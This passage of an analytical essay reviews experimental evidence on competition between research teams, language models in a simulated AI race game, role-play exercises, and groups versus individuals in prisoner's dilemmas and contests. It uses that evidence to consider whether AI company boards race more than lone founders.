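Competition does vary in some real research races. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, but a team that takes longer can produce a more accurate one. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records how long each team took and how its structure scores on objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the experimental data are.

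Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they used each protein's potential as a proxy, reasoning that proteins with high potential would attract more rivals. They estimated potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite the finished structure, based on facts that scientists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Their sample contained 20,434 structures, and they mainly compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential.

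Teams raced each other on about 6 per cent of low-potential proteins, and the rate was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Teams completed the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Because important proteins might be harder to work with, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the molecules. Their coefficients still implied a quality gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was about 0.5, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

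Stronger evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural genomics groups, which receive US federal funding to add a wide variety of structures to the archive. Only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures, so they have less to gain from publishing first. Hill and Stein found that quality fell less for high-potential proteins in these groups than among other scientists. If those proteins were simply more difficult, the fall should have been the same. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields of science, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

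Comparing structural genomics groups with other laboratories gives better evidence about rivalry than the online race does, because their incentives to be first differ in strength. However, scientists were not randomly assigned to these groups, which may differ from other laboratories in ways besides their interest in being first.

Protein structure quality is also only loosely comparable to the safety of an AI system. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971. But an AI developer may not be able to correct a mistake before it does serious harm. On the other hand, liability and the need to keep customers give a company a reason to be careful that a scientist with a poor protein structure does not have.

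Hill and Stein's study cannot measure the effect of group decisions because it did not compare teams with scientists working alone. The average protein structure in the sample had about five authors.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the Safe or Unsafe game and compared their choices with those of the human participants. Each model played against a copy of itself. The figures below cover the first five rounds and all three levels of maximum risk.

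| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models (Google) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people differed from one another much more than most models' runs did. Pham and colleagues used a computer to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two of them.

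The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. People barely changed their behaviour between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although an evolutionary model of the game predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98 to 2 per cent over that range.

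A single sentence describing the company's executive as very tolerant of risk, instead of very averse to it, raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. The two results are not directly comparable, because the sentence works as an instruction to the model, whereas the human measure describes a person's existing attitude.

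The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 37 per cent of those about the current state of a race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood more, but a sensible-looking choice does not prove that a model has followed the race.

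The study also included races with three, four and five companies, which might have helped settle the disagreement over whether extra rivals increase or reduce danger. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of another rival. They also cannot stand in for human decisions, because the models and people played so differently.

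### Teams playing developers and governments

In the online race, one person made each company's decisions. Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise, is closer to how companies work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

A standard game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Most teams have two or three members. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among different kinds of AI, without knowing what the other teams have decided. A team may keep its actions or research secret. A facilitator then decides the results and describes them.

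The technology companies usually ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority within their own teams. Cooperation was difficult, and usually happened only when a government partnered with companies or nationalised them. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI.

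These observations suggest how a company's public commitment to safety can differ from its private decisions, which the Safe or Unsafe game cannot show, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen in reality. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and helped to write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also decided the results of many actions, so their expectations could have influenced how the games unfolded. The players were unusual too, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

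The exercises included no matching games in which one person played each company, so they cannot show whether lone players would have neglected safety as often as teams did. They also included no games with only one developer, so they cannot show the effect of rivalry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that teams that debated face to face often came up with more creative actions than teams that met online, but this does not show whether discussion makes a team more or less careful, because both kinds of team held discussions.

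### The missing comparison

No published AI race experiment appears to compare teams with individuals, but the Safe or Unsafe game could be used to do so. Researchers could randomly assign people to play alone or in teams of three that discuss each choice and then make it together. Some teams should face individuals, to separate the effect of the decision-maker from that of the opponent. The payment per person would have to be the same for teams and individuals, or a difference between them might only reflect the size of the reward. The experiment would need many participants, because 338 people would fill only 56 races between three-person teams, compared with about 170 between individuals.

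A difference between teams and individuals in the first round alone could affect later rounds. Suppose individuals begin with Unsafe 50 per cent of the time and teams 70 per cent, and everyone then copies the opponent's last move. Opponents would keep swapping their first moves, so the 20-point gap would persist in every later round. Real players copy much less reliably, so the gap might shrink. There is some reason to expect teams to begin more aggressively, since groups generally compete more than individuals in simpler, single-round games.

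## Why groups compete more than individuals in one-off encounters

Since the 1980s, the psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler and their colleagues have compared how groups and individuals play the prisoner's dilemma. Two people, or two groups of usually three, learn the payoffs and often get a chance to talk to the other side. Each side then chooses to cooperate or compete. Group members share their earnings, and experimenters usually set the stakes so that each member can earn as much as someone playing alone.

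*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used a typical set of payoffs. Each side gets 60 credits if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one side competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Competing therefore earns a side 20 credits more whatever the other side does, so greed and fear are equally strong. Many people playing alone cooperate anyway, but groups do so less often.

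The size of the difference varies widely. The table includes the 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues and one from *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, by Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, in which groups of three discussed and made each choice together.

| Share of choices that were competitive | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wildschut and colleagues, players expected to discuss their choice with their own side | 14% | 50% |
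| Wildschut and colleagues, choices stayed private | 17% | 26% |
| Gong and colleagues, game with certain losses | 22% | 68% |
| Wildschut and Insko, sides with equal power | 43% | 69% |

The 9-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. The players in the third row met the same opponent ten times, so their encounters were not strictly one-off.

### What makes the difference larger

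*Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) analyzed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals from 48 experiments. Wildschut and colleagues found four conditions associated with a larger difference in how much groups and individuals competed.

One factor was that group members made a single decision together instead of each deciding separately, which makes the effect more relevant to a company board than to a loose coalition. Insko, Hoyle and colleagues had already examined, in *Individual-group discontinuity* (1988), whether three people need a consensus rule before they behave like a group. In an experiment reported in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), two sets of three people competed more when the members of each set would gain or lose together, as directors and staff who own shares in their company do.

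The difference was also larger when the two sides had a severe conflict of interest and when they could talk freely. Talking appears to help individuals reach an understanding more than it helps groups. In the 2015 experiment, students could talk to their opponents, and those playing for themselves rarely competed. In the 2025 study, nobody could talk, and individuals with equal power competed 43 per cent of the time. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differed in other ways.

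The fourth condition was the opponent's behaviour. Groups and individuals differed less when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition, than when the opponent simply cooperated or was free to choose. If a company announced that it would be careful whatever its rivals did, a rival's board might therefore respond more competitively than a lone founder would.

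### Fear, and the option to withdraw

People may compete because they distrust the other side, and they seem to distrust groups more than individuals. Before making their choices, participants in the 2025 study rated the other side on seven-point scales, such as honest to dishonest. Those facing a group gave slightly more negative ratings on average than those facing an individual (3.56 against 3.31).

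In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a competitive choice can come from fear, greed or both. Adding a safe third option helps separate them. Suppose either side in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B could also withdraw, giving both 4. A developer that is sure its rival will go fast does better by withdrawing (4) than by going fast (3). Going fast is the best choice only if there is a reasonable chance the rival will be careful and can be exploited. Fear alone should therefore lead a developer to withdraw, and any racing that continues is more likely to come from greed.

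*Individual-Group Discontinuity: Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed* reports that when players had a safe option of this kind, groups still competed more than individuals, but the difference was smaller. This implies that fear explains some of the extra competition and greed explains some of the rest.

Making an opponent seem trustworthy does not remove players' greed. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues varied the opponent's trustworthiness in a game with three choices. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with a trustworthy opponent, but neither competed significantly less. The extra cooperation must have come mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen the third option. A trustworthy opponent reassures fearful players but is also easier for greedy players to exploit.

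AI developers may not have a safe option. A company can leave the race and sell something else, but in the models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe would still harm it. If those models are right, a frightened company has less reason to withdraw than a frightened player in the laboratory.

### Greed, and support from other members

Someone who wants to exploit a cooperative opponent may hesitate when alone. In a group, other members can agree that exploiting the opponent is a good idea. To test this, Schopler and his colleagues placed trained role-players in groups and had them consistently recommend either cooperating or competing. They took the results as further evidence that greed contributes to groups competing more than individuals.

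Gong and colleagues observed something similar without role-players by recording what groups said as they played. In 13 of the 14 groups recorded in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, every time a member proposed competing for a higher profit, the others went along.

Groups also seem to care more about beating the other side. After choosing, participants in the 2025 study rated from 1 to 7 how much different reasons had mattered to them. Averaged across conditions, group members rated wanting to earn more than the other side at about 4.7, compared with 3.8 for individuals. Ratings for distrust differed less, at about 3.9 and 3.5. A statistical analysis linked the desire to win to the extra competition among groups, but participants may have adjusted their reasons to fit a choice they had already made.

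These ratings support the idea that a board could have a higher L (the loss from seeing a rival win safely) than a founder in the worked example of a race. They cannot show how much higher, because points on a questionnaire can't be converted into a share of a company's budget.

### Votes that the other side cannot see

When a group competes, the other group may not know which members were responsible. Experimenters tested whether this anonymity matters by telling some groups that the other group would learn how each member voted. Members of these groups competed less and cooperated more than members whose votes would stay secret.

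The experiment does not establish why. Members may have been ashamed to exploit people who could identify them, or may have worried about retaliation. An AI company could create a similar arrangement by publishing each director's vote on whether to release a system. The public as well as rivals could then identify how each director voted, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how directors would react.

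### Loyalty to one's own side

People may also think that a good group member ought to compete. In the 2015 experiment, Wildschut and colleagues asked each student which choice the others on their side of the room wanted them to make. About half of the group members thought the others wanted them to compete, compared with roughly a fifth of those playing for themselves. This belief predicted students' choices only if they expected to discuss them afterwards. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found a similar effect of accountability on group leaders in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*.

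Loyalty could explain why discussion tends to favour competition. The 2015 paper describes an earlier experiment in which members of three-person groups recorded their own preferences and then discussed what the group should do. Groups competed in 91 per cent of cases when two of the three members had initially wanted to compete, but cooperated in only 48 per cent when two had wanted to cooperate.

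This asymmetry can make a group more competitive than most of its members. Suppose that each person has a 30 per cent chance of initially wanting to compete, and that unanimous groups keep to their first choice. If groups followed the majority, they would compete about 22 per cent of the time. With the rates from the experiment, they would compete about 43 per cent of the time. A board of mostly cautious directors could therefore decide more aggressively than most of them would have alone.

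Conscientious members may not prevent this. Wildschut and Insko cite research that found guilt-prone people compete less when they play for themselves, but more when they play in a group and something draws their attention to the other members' interests. A director who would feel guilty about exploiting a rival might feel guiltier about failing colleagues and shareholders.

A closely related explanation is that selfishness is easier to justify in a group. Someone who takes more money for themselves can say they did it for the other members. Similarly, executives can defend an early release as a duty to investors and staff, even when they would also benefit personally.

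### A leader and a laggard

Most of these experiments gave both sides equal power, but AI developers differ in money, computing power and customers. Wildschut and Insko tested whether unequal power changes the effect. They randomly assigned 398 undergraduates to make a single choice, either as an individual facing another individual or as a member of a group facing another group.

Some students played the equal game described earlier, and others played one of two unequal games. In one, the stronger side had twice as much influence over the weaker side's earnings as the weaker side had over its own. In the other, the stronger side had twice as much control over its own earnings. The descriptions of the games imply the following payoffs.

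| Credits earned | Both cooperate | Only this side competes | Only the other side competes | Both compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal side, or weaker side in either unequal game | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Stronger side with more influence over its opponent | 50 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Stronger side with more control over its own earnings | 50 | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Groups competed more than individuals overall (74 versus 63 per cent). Stronger sides also competed more than weaker ones (80 versus 65 per cent). Weaker sides did not compete significantly more than sides with equal power.

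| Share of choices that were competitive | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 43% | 69% |
| Weaker side, opponent has more influence over it | 65% | 68% |
| Stronger side, more influence over its opponent | 84% | 87% |
| Weaker side, opponent has more control over its own earnings | 54% | 74% |
| Stronger side, more control over its own earnings | 74% | 75% |

Wildschut and Insko attribute the stronger side's behaviour to a greater desire to win. The payoffs also suggest a simpler reason. The stronger side earned 50 credits whether both sides cooperated or both competed, so it had nothing to lose from mutual competition, while the weaker side lost 20 credits if both competed.

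Groups competed more often than individuals by 26 percentage points when power was equal and by an average of about 7 points when it was unequal. A test of whether inequality reduced this difference was inconclusive (p = 0.15). Individuals in the stronger position already competed so often that groups had little room to compete more. If a leading AI company is in a similar position, handing its decisions to one person might not make it much less competitive.

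The lead in this study was permanent, however, so the study did not test how a trailing company might become reckless when it could catch up, or how a leading one might become nervous when it could fall behind. The study is more relevant to a company whose advantage is secure, such as one that controls computing power its rivals need.

An older experiment gives an extreme example of secure power. Three groups of four people folded paper figures that they could exchange for money, and one group had the right to confiscate what the others made. That group earned more than the others, and the researchers, whom Wildschut and Insko quote, wrote of its "remarkable callousness". No individuals played the same game, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one person with that right would have been kinder.

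### When losses are uncertain

The clearest exception to the usual pattern comes from a game about protection against accidents. Gong and colleagues let each side pay 45 units for protection. If both paid, neither faced any risk. If neither paid, each had a 52 per cent chance of losing 100. If only one paid, it still had a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 on top of the 45, and the other side had a 40 per cent chance of losing 100.

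In a second version, the experimenters replaced each gamble with its average loss. Each side lost 45 for certain if both paid and 52 if neither did. If only one paid, it lost 65 and the other lost 40. In both versions, a side lost less on average by not paying, whatever the other side did.

| Share of choices to pay for protection | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Certain losses | 78% | 32% |
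| Uncertain losses | 22% | 52% |

Groups cooperated much less than individuals when losses were certain, but much more when losses were uncertain. With uncertain losses, 11 of 30 recorded groups at least once rejected a proposal not to pay, mostly citing the risk. Gong and colleagues think members may have wanted to avoid blame for a loss that fell on the whole group, though they acknowledge that their data cannot confirm this.

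Most of the reversal came from individuals, whose rate of cooperation fell by 56 points when losses became uncertain, while the rate for groups rose by 20. The samples were small, with 46 groups and 64 individuals in all. Each side also played the same opponent for ten rounds at a time, so a replication with single encounters would show whether the reversal depends on repetition.

The game resembles safety investment more closely than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma does, because each side can pay a known cost to avoid an uncertain accident that either side's neglect makes more likely. A board might therefore spend more on safety than a founder would, if its members mainly thought about avoiding a loss. But players in the game gained nothing from skimping on protection except the money they saved. In an AI race, a company that cuts safety may also win a market, and that prospect would appeal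 to board members' greed. In preliminary results from a follow-up experiment, groups cooperated more than individuals even when the uncertain payoffs were gains, but by a smaller margin than when they were losses.

*Better to be safe than to be sorry* (Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser, 2006) also argues that the difference in competitiveness between groups and individuals can disappear. It describes groups as more calculating than individuals, and therefore quicker to cooperate when an opponent can retaliate, when one side moves after the other, or when the rewards change. This fits the finding in *Beyond the Group Mind* that the difference shrinks when an opponent reciprocates.

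### From students to companies

The effect has also been found beyond payoff-table games with American students. Wildschut and Insko cite diary studies of everyday encounters, an experiment in which people traded folded paper figures, and experiments with Dutch and Japanese participants. Course notes from the University of Oregon, *Quick review of main points*, describe two experiments from 1994 in which three groups competed more than three individuals, just as two groups competed more than two individuals.

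Even so, the typical participant has little in common with a company director. The participants in the 2015 and 2025 studies were British undergraduates, all women in the first and mostly women in the second. Everyone in the 2015 experiment received an extra £1 whatever they chose. Larger rewards could strengthen the temptation to exploit an opponent, or make players think harder about what they would lose if both sides competed.

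The groups were also small and temporary. Participants in the 2025 study believed they belonged to a group of about ten people who would decide by majority vote, but they never met the others, and the experimenters did not count the votes. The study therefore measures how people choose when they think of themselves as part of a group. A real board has a history, a chair and members who have learned whose judgement to trust. It could restrain an aggressive member better than three strangers, but its members could also be much more loyal to the group.

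*Essays on intrafirm and interfirm competition* (Hallila, 2024) reviewed 90 articles on how competition between groups affects their members' behaviour and concluded that the findings are unlikely to carry over directly to companies. Employees can leave for a competitor, which members of a laboratory group usually cannot do, and companies have more complicated incentives and compete for years. The review covers how members treat colleagues and competitors, not whether groups compete more than individuals, but the same objections apply to that question. For example, an AI researcher who may work for a rival next year has less reason to want that rival to fail.

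Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the difference between a board and a founder. In the experiments reported in *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (2013), people competed more when they were made more aware of belonging to a group, whether they played as individuals or in groups. These were minimal groups, which psychologists create by dividing people on some trivial basis. Founders probably identify far more strongly with their companies, so even a founder with full control and nobody to satisfy may behave more like a group member than like the lone students in these experiments.

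The form of the conflict also matters. Wildschut and colleagues' 2015 paper describes an argument that groups should compete more than individuals only when both sides gain from mutual cooperation but either can gain at the other's expense. Neither side has a reason to compete if cooperation is best for each, and they have nothing to cooperate about if one side's gain is always the other's loss. However, one experiment did find that groups competed more in a negotiation where one side's gain was the other's loss. Still, if racing is against each developer's own interest, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, these experiments give less reason to expect boards to race more than founders.

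In the usual game, competing hurts only the other side, which knows the rules. An unsafe AI system, however, could harm people who have no part in the contest. Loyalty to colleagues might lead a board to give those people little weight, or directors might be willing to outdo a rival but not to endanger bystanders. Experimenters could test this by adding a third party who loses money whenever either side competes, then comparing how often groups and individuals compete.

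## When groups reason better and compete less

Economists explain much of the laboratory evidence on groups by how people reason, rather than by distrust or loyalty. Competing earns more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and in their account people who talk a decision through are more likely to notice this than someone deciding alone. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) drew mostly on laboratory experiments and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research on games and also found that groups come closer than individuals to the textbook assumptions of rationality and selfishness.

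Rationality and selfishness are different. Someone who cooperates in a one-off dilemma may have misunderstood the payoffs, or may understand them and care about the other side. So discussion could make a group more competitive either by correcting members' misunderstanding of the payoffs or by focusing them on their shared earnings. An article on Naked Capitalism (2019) raises a third possibility, that joining a group makes people nastier to outsiders.

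A one-off dilemma can't distinguish between these explanations, because competing both raises a group's earnings and hurts its rival. Once competing stops being profitable, a group that only wants to earn more should cooperate, while a group that wants to hurt its rival may keep competing even though it earns less by doing so.

### When cooperation can last

Competing can become unprofitable when the same two sides expect to meet again. Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gave players these payoffs in each round:

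| This side's payoff | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 105 | 5 |
| Competes | 175 | 75 |

In a single round, competing earned 70 more whatever the other side did. But after each round, the players had a 90 per cent chance of playing another against the same opponent, so a match lasted ten rounds on average.

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side competes once, then competing for the rest of the match. A player who always cooperates with this opponent earns 105 per round, or 1,050 over the ten rounds a match is expected to last. A player who competes from the start earns 175 in the first round and 75 in each of the nine rounds expected to follow, or 850 in total. Competing from the start therefore earns 70 more in the first round but an expected 200 less over the match.

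More generally, let T be the payoff from competing against a cooperative opponent, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both compete, and δ the probability of another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 70/100, or 0.70. The experiment's 0.90 chance of another round is well above it. If that chance were 0.50, a player who cheated would expect 250 and one who cooperated would expect 210, so cooperation would break down.

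Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it because, as in a stag hunt, a player's best choice depends on what it expects its opponent to do. If the opponent will either follow grim trigger or always compete, a player does better with grim trigger as long as it believes the opponent is at least 26 per cent likely to follow it too.

If groups pursued their own interest more skilfully than individuals do, they would compete more in a one-off game, where competing always gives a higher payoff than cooperating. In a repeated game with these payoffs, they might cooperate more.

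### Teams that began warily and then overtook individuals

Cooper and Kagel tested this with students at Ohio State University, 104 playing alone and 116 in teams of two. Teams played teams and individuals played individuals, with a new opponent for each match. Teammates discussed each choice by text message and had to agree on it. Each teammate received the team's full earnings, so a result was worth as much to a team member as to someone playing alone. Opponents couldn't communicate, but after every round each side saw what the other had done.

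Kagel and McGee (2016) had already used the same payoffs in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, where every match lasted exactly ten rounds. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a match. "Last match" means the last one that both teams and individuals had time to play.

| Both sides cooperated in the first round | Individuals | Teams |
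|---|---|---|
| Unknown length, first match | 19% | 10% |
| Unknown length, last match | 37% | 55% |
| Exactly ten rounds, first match | 46% | 12% |
| Exactly ten rounds, last match | 39% | 52% |

In both experiments, teams cooperated less than individuals at first but more by the end. The evidence that cooperation rose faster among teams is reasonable but not overwhelming. In the simplest statistical tests, which compared whole sessions, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.075 for matches of unknown length and 0.074 for matches of ten rounds). Cooper and Kagel's regressions, which accounted for match length and players' experience, gave stronger support.

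The teams' messages help explain both the poor start and the improvement. In the first match of unknown length, 55 per cent of teams planned to compete in every round. They most often cited distrust of the other team, about twice as often as the immediate profit from competing. Psychologists' emphasis on fear therefore fits the opening rounds well.

Many teams later realised that both sides were losing money, and cooperated for a round or two, hoping their opponent would follow. This costs a team 70 for each round in which the opponent continues to compete, but earns it an extra 30 in every later round if the opponent starts cooperating too. Of the teams that switched to cooperation on their own initiative, 53 per cent gave this kind of reason. Another 24 per cent wanted to find out whether their opponent was willing to cooperate.

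Teams were also steadier than individuals. When both teams cooperated in the first round of a match, all of them did so again in the second, and only 1.4 per cent of pairs had stopped by the third, compared with 16 per cent for individuals. But teams were also slower to stop competing once both sides were doing so. When teammates discussed both changing course and continuing, they continued 87 per cent of the time.

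### Sharing the money without sharing the decision

Cooper and Kagel tested whether the effect came from having a partner rather than from talking to one. They ran sessions in which one student made every decision and a silent partner received the same earnings. These deciders behaved much like individuals. In the first match, both sides cooperated in the opening round 25 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for individuals and 16 per cent for teams in matching sessions. By the last match, the rates were 56 per cent for the deciders, 44 per cent for individuals and 68 per cent for teams. None of the differences between the deciders and individuals was statistically significant.

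Joint discussion therefore seems to matter more than responsibility for someone else's money. This fits the 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, in which students who shared their earnings competed only slightly more than others when their choices stayed private. A chief executive who made every decision privately might behave much like a founder, even though investors share the results. A board that debated its strategy might be more suspicious at first but better at learning from experience.

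### What "more rational" means

The matches of exactly ten rounds are hard to reconcile with the claim that groups follow game theory more closely. A self-interested player competes in the tenth round because cooperating then can't encourage the other side to cooperate later. If both sides foresee this, they have nothing to gain by cooperating in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two perfectly rational and selfish players who knew this about each other would therefore compete throughout.

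Experienced teams instead cooperated in the opening round more than half the time. They made more money this way because real opponents often reciprocated. In the early matches, cooperating in the first round raised a team's expected earnings for the match by 22 units and an individual's by 92. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, even though they had less to gain from it. It is therefore safer to describe these groups as better at learning what pays than as closer to the textbook solution, which pays best in a one-off dilemma but did not here.

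Teams may also have little advantage when cooperation is easy. *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies* (Cason and Mui, 2018) compared three-person groups with individuals in a repeated dilemma. When each side could see exactly what the other had done, both cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. As Cooper and Kagel point out, the payoffs favoured cooperation so strongly that they left little room for a difference.

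*Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity Reduction Through the Anticipation of Future Interaction* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 2001) found that expecting to face the same opponent again also made groups less competitive, narrowing the gap between them and individuals. This suggests that groups can take the future into account before they have had several matches to learn from.

### One joint bid or many separate payments

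An AI race also resembles what economists call a contest, in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize and loses the money whether or not it wins. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 60, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both spend 15, spending one more unit raises a player's chance by about 1/60. That increase is worth about 1, which just covers its cost, so the equilibrium is for each to spend 15.

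People in contest experiments usually bid more than the equilibrium amount. *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?* (Sheremeta and Zhang, 2010) compared individuals with two-person teams that made a single bid after discussion. The teams bid about 25 per cent less than the individuals and earned more as a result. The study found that teams learned to bid less by talking and negotiating.

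Abbink and colleagues (2010) found the reverse in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*. Their groups had no joint budget, and each member decided separately how much to pay to raise the group's chance of winning. The groups spent considerably more than individuals did, and spending rose further when members could punish one another after seeing what each had paid.

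Self-interest alone would not explain this extra spending. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta (2025), in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, used groups of three and paid 60 units to each member of the winning group. If each group has spent 15 units, an extra unit from one member is worth about 1 unit to each of the three members. The member who spends it bears the whole cost, so each would rather let a teammate pay. Selfish members should therefore stop when their group's total reaches 15, which is what one person would spend in the same contest. If the three acted together and counted everyone's winnings, they would spend 45.

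In the experiment, groups spent about 60 in a single contest and about 45 on average over 20 repeated ones. In the single contest, each member paid about 20 for an even chance of winning 60, so spending used up two-thirds of the prize's expected value. The temptation to leave the cost to others was clearly too weak to keep spending down. The average of 45 equals what each of two perfectly united groups would spend, but this may be a coincidence, since individuals also overspend in contests.

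The two kinds of group probably differ in who can limit spending. A team making one bid has to agree on a number, so a member who sees that the bid will lose money can argue for a lower one. When members pay separately, a careful member can cut only their own payment, while someone who badly wants to win, or doesn't want to let the others down, can raise the group's total without persuading anybody.

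A board that sets an annual budget is more like a team with one bid, while research teams that each decide how hard to push are more like a group whose members pay separately. A board could approve a slower schedule and its staff could still work long hours to catch a competitor. However, these contests leave out an important part of an AI race. Players keep the money they don't spend, but an AI company that spends less on speed may or may not put those resources into safety.

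### What a rival group changes

Experiments with separate payments can also measure the effect of rivalry itself, because researchers can remove the other group. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, put Dutch students in groups of six and gave each student €2 to keep or contribute. A contribution added €0.60 to the earnings of all six members, so it cost the contributor €1.40 and gave the other five €3 in total.

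These incentives were the same with and without a rival. In a pilot with about 30 people in each condition, 70 per cent contributed when their group faced another group. Without a rival, 36 per cent contributed under one set of payoffs and 38 per cent under another. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (1996) likewise found that people were more willing to contribute at the start of a 40-round game when their group had a rival.

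This extra effort helped the group but was wasteful overall, because with a rival, a group's contributions only won it a larger share of a fixed bonus. If all 12 players contributed, each ended with €3.60, compared with €5.60 if nobody did. An AI company's employees might also work harder for their own side when they have a competitor, even if all the companies would be better off slowing down. The students contributed money to help their group win, though, and did not choose between speed and safety.

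Competition also made people more willing to punish teammates who had kept their money. In Rebers and Koopmans's main experiment, 122 participants could pay to reduce a teammate's earnings by three times the amount they spent. The increase in punishment came from people who expected others to punish too, because this expectation influenced them more when their group was competing. Staff at a company may feel a similar pressure if they worry that colleagues will resent them for slowing a project.

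### Do members want to help their side or beat the other?

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to separate people's feelings about their own group from their feelings about its rival. In the ordinary version of their contest, each student had two live teammates and three live opponents. In a second version, the computer replaced the opponents with decisions that earlier participants had made, so beating them hurt nobody. In a third, it replaced the teammates as well, so spending more could neither help nor harm anyone else.

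Average spending hardly differed between versions of the experiment with and without human teammates or opponents. If people overspend because they want to help their teammates or defeat their opponents, it should have been lower in the versions without them. In every version, spending began at about 20 units per person and fell to between 10 and 15 by the end. Telling some students that the groups reflected a shared taste in paintings made no significant difference either.

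This result counts against the idea that hostility to a rival group drives most of the spending. People may spend because they enjoy winning or misjudge the odds, and both could happen without living opponents. However, each version with living teammates included only 30 students who knew about the shared taste and 30 who did not, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Its groups were also made up of strangers who never talked. Wildschut and Insko measured a desire to outdo an opponent, which may arise only when people have thought about or met that opponent.

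When the opponents were only recordings, students cared more about their own payoffs, and those who had paid a larger share of the group's costs were less satisfied with the group. With live opponents, students focused somewhat more on the group's success. A rival company could therefore make employees less inclined to argue about who is doing the most work, even if it didn't make them hate that company.

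### Which account fits AI development

The psychological and economic accounts both predict that groups will compete more than individuals in a single encounter, so one-off games can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for repeated encounters. If groups have a lasting tendency towards greed and fear, teams should remain more competitive than individuals. If groups are better at learning what pays, they should become as cooperative as individuals wherever cooperation is profitable. Cooper and Kagel interpret their results as a combination, with distrust having more influence at first and learning having more influence later.

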